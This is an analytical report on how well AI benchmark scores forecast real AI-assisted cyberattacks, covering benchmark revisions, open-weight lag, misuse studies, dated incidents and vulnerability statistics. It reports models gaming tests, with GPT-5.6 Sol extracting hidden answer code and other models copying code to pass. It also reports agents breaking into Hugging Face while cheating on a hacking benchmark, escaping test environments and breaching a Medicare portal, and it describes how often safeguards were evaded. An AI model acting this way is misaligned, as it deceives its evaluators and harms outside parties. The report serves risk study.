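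Revising a benchmark's tasks can raise or lower scores, and can also change how two models compare. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis coding index. But in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Astra at 62 and Sol at 55, and attributed the 7-point gap mainly to Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a test of answering questions about code. By those scores, the coding index did provide some warning of Astra's jump in hacking ability.

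Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. When Fable's safeguards block a request, a less capable model answers instead, which lowers Fable's benchmark score. The article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can adjust these safeguards at any time. An outsider who tests Fable twice could therefore mistake a change in the safeguards for a change in the model's ability.

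Cheating produced the widest gap in the table. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts this as failure, and by that rule Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But testers can only apply that rule to cheating they notice. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes models that were supposed to move a whole project to a new technology but instead copied the old code, which passed the usual tests because it still worked. Undetected cheating inflates a coding score. The inflation can partly reflect hacking ability, since breaking into the answer file takes some of the same skill, but the score doesn't show how much.

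### Corrections to hacking scores

Scores on hacking benchmarks change meaning in the same ways, and Epoch AI had to correct several of them before combining them in its cyber index. About 5% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym have descriptions too vague to work from, so Epoch AI treats 95% as a perfect score. For ExploitGym it uses 65%, because the benchmark's creators estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allow an attacker to run code. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898, which is 17% of the total and 27% of the estimated maximum.

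An error in a benchmark's assumed ceiling distorts capability estimates most when models score close to that ceiling. Suppose two models score 90% and 94% on a benchmark with a slope as steep as ARC-AGI's. Epoch AI's formula puts them 2.6 points apart in capability if the true ceiling is 100%, but 7.9 points apart if it is 95%. At the general index's pace of 14 points a year, those gaps equal about two months and almost seven months of progress. ExploitGym was less sensitive to this error when Epoch AI made its correction, because the best models still scored far below any plausible ceiling. CyberGym is a bigger concern because Epoch AI suspects that the benchmark's prompt doesn't make clear enough which flaw the model has to use, and that even 95% is too high a ceiling.

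OpenAI's capture-the-flag results come from two incompatible setups. OpenAI tested o3 and earlier models on the original setup, then rebuilt the test for GPT-5 and later models. Epoch AI records the two sets of results as separate benchmarks, because a single trend line would mix the models' progress with the effect of changing the test.

The early version of Mythos Preview and the much stronger April release shared a name, so the meaning of a score depends on which version was tested. Epoch AI attributes part of the public dispute about the model to confusion between the two. People who said it was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5 were roughly right about the early version. Mixing the two versions makes the jump in capability look smaller than it was.

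Contamination is a problem here too, because write-ups of old vulnerabilities are public. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in September, about four months after Cheng and colleagues published the first results. OpenAI then tested it on 20 flaws from June to August 2026 in the same JavaScript engine and reported a success rate of 39.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% on ExploitBench to 5.5% on the new flaws, or 11.5% when fewer runs hit a length limit. Memorization can't explain the whole drop, because the new test requires full control, whereas ExploitBench normally gives credit for partial progress. Some of the new flaws may not allow full control at all. But someone who knew only the perfect score would greatly overestimate how often Astra can exploit a new vulnerability.

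AISI deliberately controls one source of drift by capping each task at 2.5 million tokens, so that old and new models are tested under the same conditions. AISI also needs the cap to estimate a time horizon, because it causes enough failures to fit a curve. If a model succeeds at almost everything up to the longest task, at 12 hours, the point where its success rate falls to 80% lies outside the data and could be 20 hours or 2,000.

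AISI's figures understate what the models can do because it caps the tokens they can use. On its cyber ranges it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that more would help, especially with recent models. The capped trend therefore probably understates how fast capabilities are improving for an attacker who can pay for more tokens. METR has a related difficulty with software tasks. As its tests saturate, the results depend more on how it analyses them. METR (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but changed older models' horizons less, so the correction altered the trend as well as the individual estimates.

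### Joining two halves of a broken series

When a test setup changes, researchers can sometimes make the old and new scores comparable by running a few models on both versions. Suppose the best model on a hacking benchmark scored 40% under the old setup, and its developer has since withdrawn it. The testers then raise the token budget, and the next model scores 62%. The apparent 22-point jump may come partly from the larger budget.

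Four older models are still available, so the testers run them on both setups. With the bigger budget, the models gain 8, 10, 12 and 18 points, from oldest to newest, an average of 12. On that basis, the withdrawn model would have scored about 52% under the new setup, and the real improvement is 10 points.

But the four gains differ a good deal, and nobody knows what the withdrawn model's own gain would have been. The usual 95% margin for predicting one more case is

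t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of models run on both setups, s is the standard deviation of their gains and t is a multiplier that allows for the small sample. Here n is 4, s is 4.3 and t is 3.18, which gives a margin of about 15 points. The real improvement could be anything from −5 to 25. If scores on this benchmark normally rise two points a month, the link has added more than seven months of uncertainty in either direction, as much as Mythos Preview's whole lead over Epoch AI's trend. Fourteen reruns with the same spread would still leave a margin of about 10 points.

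The average may also be the wrong correction. In this example, newer models gain more from the bigger budget, as AISI found with real models. If that pattern extends to the withdrawn model, it would have gained 20 points, leaving only 2 points of real improvement. Running that model on the new setup before it was withdrawn would have been much better, because the comparison at the break would then need no estimate.

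METR did something like this when it revised its tasks and changed its testing software in January 2026. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available, and the new horizons mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. This is reassuring, though not a demanding test when the intervals are wide. (GPT-5.6 Sol's later estimate of 11.3 hours had an interval of 5 to 40.)

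Linking scores across benchmarks works less well when the tasks are entirely new. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro but 0% on DeepSWE, where GPT-5.5 led with 70% (ProPakistani, 2026). No fixed adjustment converts one scale into the other, and a score of zero doesn't show how far a model is from solving the easiest task.

### Which scores get published

AI companies choose which results to announce and have an obvious reason to prefer flattering ones. OpenAI's coding table put GPT-6 Astra first on DeepSWE with 74.1%, but Vellum points out that it left out Muse Spark 1.3, for which Meta had reported 75.4% earlier the same week. Companies also report scores on tests that nobody else can run. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor 68.5%. OpenAI published nothing about what the tasks were or who had checked them.

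Replacing benchmarks once models score near the maximum introduces a subtler bias. Designers want a new test to be hard, and Pigott chose the final 100 tasks partly because current models struggled with them. Some of those failures will have been due to bad luck or quirks of the particular models. The next models won't share all of these quirks, so their scores will tend to rise even if they are no better overall. Scores on the new benchmark are therefore likely to rise faster than ability at first and then level off when the test saturates, and neither trend is a good guide to the pace of progress.

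Replacing benchmarks also keeps each series of scores short. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified as its yardstick for eighteen months and SWE-Bench Pro for five. The security company Armadin had also concluded by late 2025 that public hacking tests were "totally saturated", according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. If a new ability takes a year or two to show up in recorded attacks, a benchmark may be obsolete before anyone can check whether its scores predicted them.

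The usual response is to combine many benchmarks into an index, as Epoch AI does. Overlapping results link old tests to new ones, so a harder test can replace a saturated one without breaking the series. An index also works when some scores are missing, as long as companies don't leave out the bad ones on purpose.

But the formula doesn't adjust for whether a model remembered an answer or reasoned its way to it, or whether a score reflects one attempt or the best of sixteen. The other benchmarks dilute an error in any single one, but if testers everywhere raise their token budgets in the same year, all the scores rise together and the increase appears in the index as a gain in ability. To find the faults it corrected, Epoch AI read footnotes and wrote to the people who had built the tests.

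## From a capable model to a recorded attack: access, use and delay

Every stage between a model's test score and a published report of an attack takes time. The table gives a rough length for each stage except two, which have no usable figure. The figure for access is based on repeated testing, but those for use and publication are based on a few studies and cases.

| Stage | Best estimate | Spread |
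|---|---|---|
| Score to release | same day | several months if the developer restricts the model |
| Release to attackers' access | 4–7 months if they have to wait for an open-weight model | 0 for a model on general sale, up to 10 for open-weight models in 2025 |
| Access to use | a few months at most | hours to about six months |
| Use to successful attack | unknown for real targets | under an hour on undefended test systems |
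| Attack to detection | unknown | some attacks never come to light |
| Detection to publication | about two months | weeks to about three months |

For an ability that only a restricted model has at first, the stages with figures add up to somewhere between five and sixteen months.

### From score to release

Companies usually publish coding scores on the day they launch a model, so the first stage often takes no time. Open-weight models can be an exception, because some developers offer the model as an online service first and release the weights later. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to release its weights by July 27. The public got official hacking results on July 23, four days before the planned release, in a joint assessment by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro*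 (Maier, 2026) describes the same pattern in October, when Moonshot announced the new model's benchmark gains on October 24 and promised the weights by November 4. Those eleven days were enough time to warn people but not to replace any equipment.

Developers can also hold a model back for much longer, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Trusted defenders used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

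Staff at AI companies work with new models before anyone outside has seen a benchmark score, so an attack can come before the score is public. One of the two models behind the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 was still unreleased.

### How attackers get access

When a model is on general sale, an attacker only has to open an account and get past the safeguards. Refusals seem to slow people down more than they stop them. In a RAND experiment with chatbots from 2025, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. Newer safeguards may work better. Fasano and colleagues tried simple ways of getting around safeguards in simulated tests. These worked 64% to 100% of the time on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but never on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. However, Anthropic was comparing its own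 product with a competitor's, and a determined attacker would also try more sophisticated methods.

Attackers who can't get past the safeguards on a closed model can wait for an open-weight model that is about as good. Researchers measure this open-weight lag by finding an older closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on self-contained hacking tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on general ability as well as hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* has the newest estimate, which places GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI. The often-quoted range of four to eight months comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which took it from outside data.

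| Source | Ability compared | Open-weight models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, *Frontier AI Trends Report* | general | leading models | 4–8 |
| AISI, internal tests | hacking | releases of January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier* | hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| CAISI | general | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Barry | hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

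CAISI's two results are a reason not to use one lag for every skill. GLM-5.2 resembled a December 2025 model in general ability and a February 2026 model in hacking, so estimating its hacking ability from its general ability would have placed it two months too far back.

Barry's figure may be higher than AISI's because the closed models jumped in April, not because open-weight developers slowed down. AISI had cautioned that its estimate did not predict how soon open-weight models would match that jump. GLM-5.3 came out in mid-August. Six to seven months earlier was January or February, before Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's scale. Fasano and colleagues nevertheless write that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits on its own. Both findings can be right if GLM-5.3 has the same skill but succeeds less often. In Irregular's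 tests, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model.

The lag also depends on whether it is measured by a model's first success or its typical performance. Kimi K3 captured AISI's simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already done so, the best of them in seven of ten, so by first success Kimi K3 had joined the leading group. But it completed only 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models, and it never ran code of its own choosing in any of the 41 ExploitBench cases, while the best models did so in about 20. The first success matters more to a criminal who can keep retrying, which is cheap with some open-weight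 models. AISI paid about $85 for a full run on a cyber range with Opus 4.6, and estimates the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Coding scores are a poor guide to which open-weight model will close the gap in hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot says the model rivals top US models on coding, but that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. The model's coding score would therefore exaggerate the danger, at least until somebody trains the missing skill back in. By contrast, someone who looked only at coding scores would have underrated GLM-5.3. Z.ai's own results put it ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, although it did worse than Western models on other coding and security tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding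 capabilities* (2026). The CyberGym result is weak evidence of a real lead, because the benchmark has its own problems near the top of its scale.

### What attackers have done with access

The largest public study of misuse comes from Anthropic, which can see what its customers ask for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorted 13,873 observed actions into the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score allots up to 35 points for the person's apparent intent, skill and evasiveness, up to 35 for what the model and the interface could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or possible consequences.

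The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Most accounts (574, or 69%) used Claude to prepare by having it help build tools, nearly always malware. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered, and these had the highest average risk of any group, at 56.4 points against 46.8 overall. The kinds of help people asked for changed little during the year, apart from a slight shift from building malware towards work inside a victim's network.

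If the accounts divided about evenly between the two halves, chance could explain a difference of 6 or 7 points, but not one of 23. The more serious doubts concern which accounts are in the sample and what the score measures. Guru and colleagues could study only people whom Anthropic had caught, and they kept only accounts with enough detail to classify. They acknowledge that better detection may account for part of the rise. The score also gives points for what the model could contribute, so it may go up when Anthropic releases a better model even if attackers' requests stay the same. In a statistical test of whether model ability leads to misuse, the measure of misuse would then partly reflect model ability.

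The risk score doesn't show how many attacks succeeded, either. Guru and colleagues add its three parts instead of multiplying them so that an account still gets a score when one part is missing, such as when someone has built working malware but has no known victim. They say the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will work.

The study gives only a rough idea of how quickly attackers take up a new ability. Irregular found that models solved almost none of its hardest private hacking tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. The rise in risky accounts came in the same half-year, so the delay could have been one month or five. Attackers who were already using Claude probably benefited from a better version immediately. Others were slower to start. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a study of conversations among cybercriminals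 from January to July 2025 that found them generally sceptical of AI's usefulness for attacks.

AISI commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial measuring how much AI helps people with little hacking skill. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the trial, which gave 157 people security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to leading chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. The challenges formed three chains, each a complete attack.

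Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. If half of the participants were novices, each group had about 39 novices, and chance could produce a gap of around 20 points. AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain, which may mean that it mainly got people started and kept them from giving up.

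The result was out of date within months. RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck. The models were newer and could also run commands themselves instead of advising a person, so the effects of these two changes can't be separated. One model also saved time by using progress that another had left on the target system, and nobody was defending the systems. Even so, the change from near-universal failure to complete success is too large for these details to explain away.

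Coding scores hardly reflected that change, which came in the months when SWE-bench Verified scores had stalled. Even a more accurate coding score would not have shown that novices no longer had to carry out the steps themselves.

Aguirre and colleagues published their trial results on May 28, 2026, more than eight months after the first participants started. That delay is longer than most estimates of the open-weight lag. Such a trial is the best way to measure uplift, the help AI gives beyond other tools, but the models it tests may be obsolete before anyone can act on the results.

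### From use to a published incident

There is little evidence on how long attackers take to turn AI's help into a successful attack on a real target. RAND's one-hour figure is a lower bound, because attackers on a real network first have to find a way in, and they face defenders. The delay can be short when somebody else has already found the flaw. Lee reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received them. VulnCheck tracks the time from a vulnerability's publication to its exploitation, but its data cover attacks in general, not only those that use AI.

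Where the model runs largely determines whether anyone notices that an attacker used AI. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* ranks AI providers' logs as the clearest evidence because they record exactly what the attacker asked for. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no such log. Investigators then have to look for traces of AI in the malware or the speed of the intrusion, and often only the victim and a hired response company have that evidence. An attacker can also divide the work among several providers so that none sees the whole operation.

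The release of a good open-weight model can increase the number of AI-assisted attacks and reduce the number that anyone recognizes as AI-assisted. A count based on providers' logs might fall as attackers switch from the providers' models to the open-weight one.

Publication adds a further delay, which companies partly control. They need time to investigate and warn victims, and they may have commercial reasons to publicise some cases and not others.

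### Four dated cases

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign, which it called GTG-1002, against companies and government agencies. The attackers used Claude Code to carry out much of the operation, while people chose the targets and made the important decisions. Anthropic said it first noticed the campaign in mid-September.

The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* describes a May 2026 case in which a criminal group planned to use a zero-day exploit against many victims at once. Google discovered the flaw and had it repaired before the attack began. Google has high confidence that the group used an AI model both to find the flaw and to exploit it, though it doesn't think the model was its own Gemini. Some of the published evidence is the style of the code, which included tutorial-like comments and an invented severity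 rating. This is good evidence that AI wrote the program, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw.

The other two cases are accidents involving OpenAI's own systems. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that earlier test results had shown that models could do this.

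| Case | Comparable ability on benchmarks | Event | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | single tasks in the second half of 2025; whole intrusions in early 2026 | noticed in mid-September 2025 | November 2025 |
| Zero-day exploit found by Google | late autumn 2025, on Irregular's hardest tasks | by May 2026, stopped before use | May 2026 |
| Medicare portal | April 2026 at the latest, if it took no more than GPT-5.5's level of skill | June 2026 | September 2026, to the Australian government |
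| Hugging Face | April and May 2026 | July 2026 | July 21, 2026 |

Dating the benchmark result for GTG-1002 takes some judgment, because it depends on which test counts as comparable to the attack. Claude Code did much of the work of a whole intrusion in that campaign. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* records that every publicly evaluated model still scored zero on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. The first successes came in early 2026, several months after the campaign. The benchmark result probably came later because CyScenarioBench measures a model working alone, while the attackers had written software to direct Claude and could step in when it went wrong.

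In the other three cases, the benchmark results came before the attack, by about two months for Medicare, three for Hugging Face and perhaps six for the zero-day. The zero-day figure is the least certain because nobody has publicly identified the model used. If it was a small open-weight model, the record score at the time had little to do with the attack.

In the summer of 2025, coding scores showed that models had become good at repairing software. That was a reasonable cause for general concern, but the scores didn't indicate when harm would occur. SWE-bench Verified scores barely changed over the next six months, so an observer who relied on them for warning would have become less concerned. During those same months, Anthropic caught GTG-1002, Irregular's hardest tasks went from nearly impossible to mostly solved, and the share of risky accounts rose sharply.

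Coding scores gave a better warning in April 2026, when Mythos Preview's lead would have alerted an observer two or three months before the OpenAI accidents. But the observer would have been watching for criminals with access to a strong model, and the accidents came from a developer's own agents.

### Whether laboratory accidents belong in the count

The Hugging Face intrusion harmed a real company, and Epoch AI points out that it would have been a serious crime if a person had done it. A statistic meant to cover all harm from AI hacking should include it. The intrusion was also not an isolated event. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers in which agents left their test environments and hacked into outside systems.

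But the statistics also include accidents, and two of the delays don't apply to them, because no attacker has to get access to the model or decide to use it. Developers often switch off safeguards when they test hacking ability, so the models in these accidents may be more dangerous than any on sale. The number of accidents also depends on how much testing companies do and how well they isolate it. A company that ran twice as many tests under the same conditions would probably have about twice as many accidents, even if its models didn't change. In the Hugging Face case, the hacking benchmark was part of the cause, because the models broke in to cheat on it. If benchmark activity and incidents rose together, part of the reason would be that tests cause accidents.

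It makes most sense to count deliberate attacks and accidents separately. The count of attacks by people with hostile intent is the right one for judging whether coding scores are an early sign of misuse. Accidents would ideally be counted per thousand hours of agents' work, so that more testing does not look like greater danger. A company deciding how securely to isolate its tests needs the accident count. Public benchmark scores arrive too late for that decision, because the danger begins while the model is running in those tests, before the scores are published.

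With so few cases, mixing attempts and successes would have a large effect on the count. Of the four cases in the table, only GTG-1002 is a completed attack by an outsider. Google stopped the zero-day before anyone used it, so it should be counted as an attempt rather than a success.

### A formula for the delay

Statisticians describe an effect that arrives gradually with a distributed-lag model. A simple version for recorded attacks is

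H(t) = h + b × [w₀A(t) + w₁A(t − 1) + w₂A(t − 2)]

H(t) is the number of attacks recorded in quarter t, and h is the number that would be recorded without any new ability. A(t) is the extra hacking ability that attackers can use in that quarter. Each point of it eventually adds b attacks per quarter. The weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ sum to 1 and give the share of the effect that appears in the same quarter, one quarter later and two quarters later. They cover all the delays after access, including the time it takes to learn to use the model, carry out an attack, detect it and publish it.

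In an invented example, h is 100, b is 5, and the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A new model raises the best available hacking ability by 10 points in the second quarter, and nothing else improves. If the developer releases it to everybody at once, A is 10 from the second quarter on. Recorded attacks in that quarter are 100 + 5 × (0.2 × 10) = 110. In the third quarter they are 100 + 5 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 10) = 135, and from the fourth quarter on they stay at 150.

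The model is identical in every row of the next table, and so are its benchmark scores. Only access and defence differ.

| Recorded attacks per quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everybody at once | 100 | 110 | 135 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Restricted until an open-weight model matches it in quarter 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 110 | 135 | 150 |
| Same, but attackers get 40% of the benefit by evading safeguards | 100 | 104 | 114 | 126 | 141 | 150 |
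| Restricted, and defenders use the time to cut b from 5 to 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 106 | 121 | 130 |

In the second row, restriction delays the whole rise by six months but doesn't make it smaller. The third row is harder to interpret because leaky safeguards spread the rise over five quarters, leaving no clear jump to match with the jump in scores. The fourth row shows why defenders are given a head start. If they repair enough software before attackers catch up, the harm is permanently lower. Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July intrusion, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

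Suppose a forecaster has data only from a period of open release, as in the first row, where the delay from a benchmark score to a recorded attack averages 1.1 quarters, or about three months. If the next developer restricts its model, the forecaster expects 150 attacks in the fourth quarter but sees 110, and may decide that model ability has stopped mattering just as the rise begins. In the second row, the delay averages 3.1 quarters, or about nine months. If a forecaster learned from that data and a company then released the weights of an equally capable model without waiting, the attacks would start six months sooner than the forecaster expected.

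### Why past delays do not carry forward

More data of the same kind would not solve this problem, because the delay depends on decisions that change. A few companies and governments can change the delay for everybody. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar objection to economic forecasts in 1976. He argued that a relationship that held under one policy may not hold under another, because people adapt to the new policy.

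AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the best models fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. The midpoint fell by about two and a half months. If that happened over one year, open-weight models made 14.5 months' worth of progress in twelve. For attackers who rely on open weights, the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI found for hacking tasks would have shortened to about 3.9 months. A chart of the best models' scores would not have shown this faster improvement.

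Policy can change the lag without any change in open-weight models. The Next Web notes that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open-source ones so far. If a review delayed a closed model by a month but didn't delay its open-weight competitors, the measured lag would shrink by a month. Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro tends to lengthen the lag, but the next company may decide differently. One company's release can end the wait for all attackers, because they can use whichever open-weight model is best.

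A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by measuring the delay from when attackers get access instead of from when the score appears. Government institutes now test leading open-weight models within weeks of their launch, so forecasters can observe the date of access rather than guess it from an old average. But the remaining delays may also change. If attackers move from monitored services to models on their own machines, detection will take longer, and more of the attacks will never be recorded as AI-assisted.

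## What incident statistics count, and how reporting changes move them

Nobody has a complete count of cyberattacks. Anyone who wants to know whether harm is rising has to use a figure that somebody keeps for another purpose, such as cataloguing software flaws or settling insurance claims. The figure may rise because attackers did more damage, but also because a new law made more victims report or because its keeper began accepting more kinds of evidence. The main harm series, meaning counts or costs of attacks plotted over time, are these:

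| Series | What enters | Who decides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability disclosures | flaws with a CVE entry | software makers and others who may assign CVE numbers | flaws nobody reports, and whether anyone attacked |
| Exploited-vulnerability lists | CVEs with evidence of use in attacks | the keeper of the list | attacks with stolen passwords, and flaws without a CVE |
| Incident-response caseloads | intrusions for which victims seek outside help | the victim, then the response company | victims who notice nothing or cope alone |
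| Police complaints | crimes that victims report | the victim | most cybercrime |
| Insurance and ransom data | claims, and payments that analysts can trace | insurers and analysts | uninsured victims and untraced payments |
| AI-incident databases | events with a public account | the database's editors | attacks in which nobody noticed the AI |

The first two series count flaws rather than attacks, so a flaw appears once on a list of exploited vulnerabilities whether attackers used it against one company or ten thousand.

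### Vulnerability disclosures

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examines flaws disclosed and exploited from January to August 2026. Greig (2026) gives the main figures in *Google*, an article for the news site The Record. Disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. CISA reported in September that the year's total had passed 67,000, and experts projected 96,000 by the end of December. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the total was above 100,000 by 18 November.

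The number of vulnerabilities disclosed is a poor measure of harm. Google's researchers believe that AI is speeding up discovery, and they are probably right, but many disclosures come from people who looked for flaws so that the maker could fix them. A year of heavy disclosure may therefore leave software safer. A few companies can also change the total. Google found that many of this year's disclosures came from a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink. The count also depends on which bugs people judge to be security problems. Django's developers, for example, classified one of their two misplaced dollar signs as a security problem but not the other.

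High-risk flaws are more closely tied to harm than disclosed flaws in general. Google calls a flaw high-risk if attackers could exploit it reliably, without a major obstacle, and with a direct effect on security. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that disclosures of these flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, but their share of all disclosures rose only from 2.6% to 3.3%.

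The catalogue also contains very little of what AI has found so far. Anthropic announced 23,019 findings by Claude in May 2026, but only 126 had become published CVEs when Garrity checked them for VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026). Some of the others may be duplicates or harmless. If several thousand get entries next year, disclosures will jump because of what a model could do in spring 2026.

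### Two counts of exploited vulnerabilities

Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose 67%, from 10.6 to 17.6. Zero-days rose from about eight a month to eleven, so n-days, which make up the rest, must have risen from two or three a month to about seven. Google suspects that attackers are using AI to compare old and new versions of a program and to read disclosure notices, because this is easier than finding a new flaw.

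One of Google's examples is a flaw in software from BeyondTrust, which makes remote-access tools. Hacktron AI, a firm on the defenders' side, found the flaw with an autonomous research agent. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. The attackers could start from the published result, and Greig doesn't say whether they used AI themselves.

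Garrity's study for VulnCheck shows that exploitation has grown more slowly than the number of new CVEs. VulnCheck recorded the first evidence of exploitation for 495 vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published CVEs grew by 45%. Attackers exploited about 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication, similar to the 196 and 194 that Garrity gives for 2024 and 2025. The ratio of newly exploited vulnerabilities to new CVEs fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% a year later, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). Garrity concludes that the effect of AI has been "real but modest". He also warns that the count for recent CVEs will grow, because attackers often start exploiting a flaw months or years after its disclosure.

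The two companies' totals for 2025 differ by a factor of seven. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, has a third count.

| Count | What qualifies | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | flaws disclosed and exploited in the period | 127 | 141 by the end of August |
| Rapid7 | newly disclosed flaws with a severity score of 7 to 10 | 146 | not yet published |
| VulnCheck | flaws of any age with first evidence of exploitation in the period | 884 | 495 by the end of June |

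The age of the flaws explains part of the difference. VulnCheck will add a ten-year-old flaw if evidence of an attack turns up today, whereas Google's total, as Greig describes it, covers only flaws that became public in the same period. But VulnCheck's list for 2025 still has 336 flaws that were exploited within 31 days of publication, which is 2.6 times Google's number.

The rest probably comes from how much evidence each company accepts. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's earliest reports of exploitation came from 79 sources. Patchstack, which protects WordPress websites, was first for 70 vulnerabilities, and CISA was first for 19. VulnCheck also runs real, vulnerable machines as bait and saw attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws. CISA's list included only 12 of those 61. A list with many small sources will contain many flaws in website plugins, and content management systems such as WordPress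 made up a third of VulnCheck's total.

This breadth also affects the trend. VulnCheck's count of exploited CVEs rose sharply from 2024, and Garrity links the rise to three companies, including Patchstack, that had begun assigning CVE numbers to WordPress plugin flaws on a large scale. A flaw without a number could not have entered the list, however many sites attackers had used it to break into. Coding scores also rose steeply in those years, so a chart of the two would have looked like evidence that one led to the other.

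Google's and VulnCheck's series also differ for 2026. VulnCheck's half-year total is 12% above its 2025 half-year average, while Google's monthly rate is up 67%. Google's figures include July and August, but that probably doesn't explain the gap. If Google's count had risen by only 12% up to June, it would have had to include about 35 exploited flaws in each of July and August, three times the rate for the earlier months. On early exploitation, Google's count of zero-days rose, while the number of flaws that VulnCheck found exploited on or before the day of publication fell from an average of 128 per half-year to 116. A researcher testing whether coding scores lead exploitation could get different answers from the two companies' data.

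### Why the median time to exploitation fell

In VulnCheck's data, the median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. This median can fall because attackers get faster or because there are more new vulnerabilities for them to attack.

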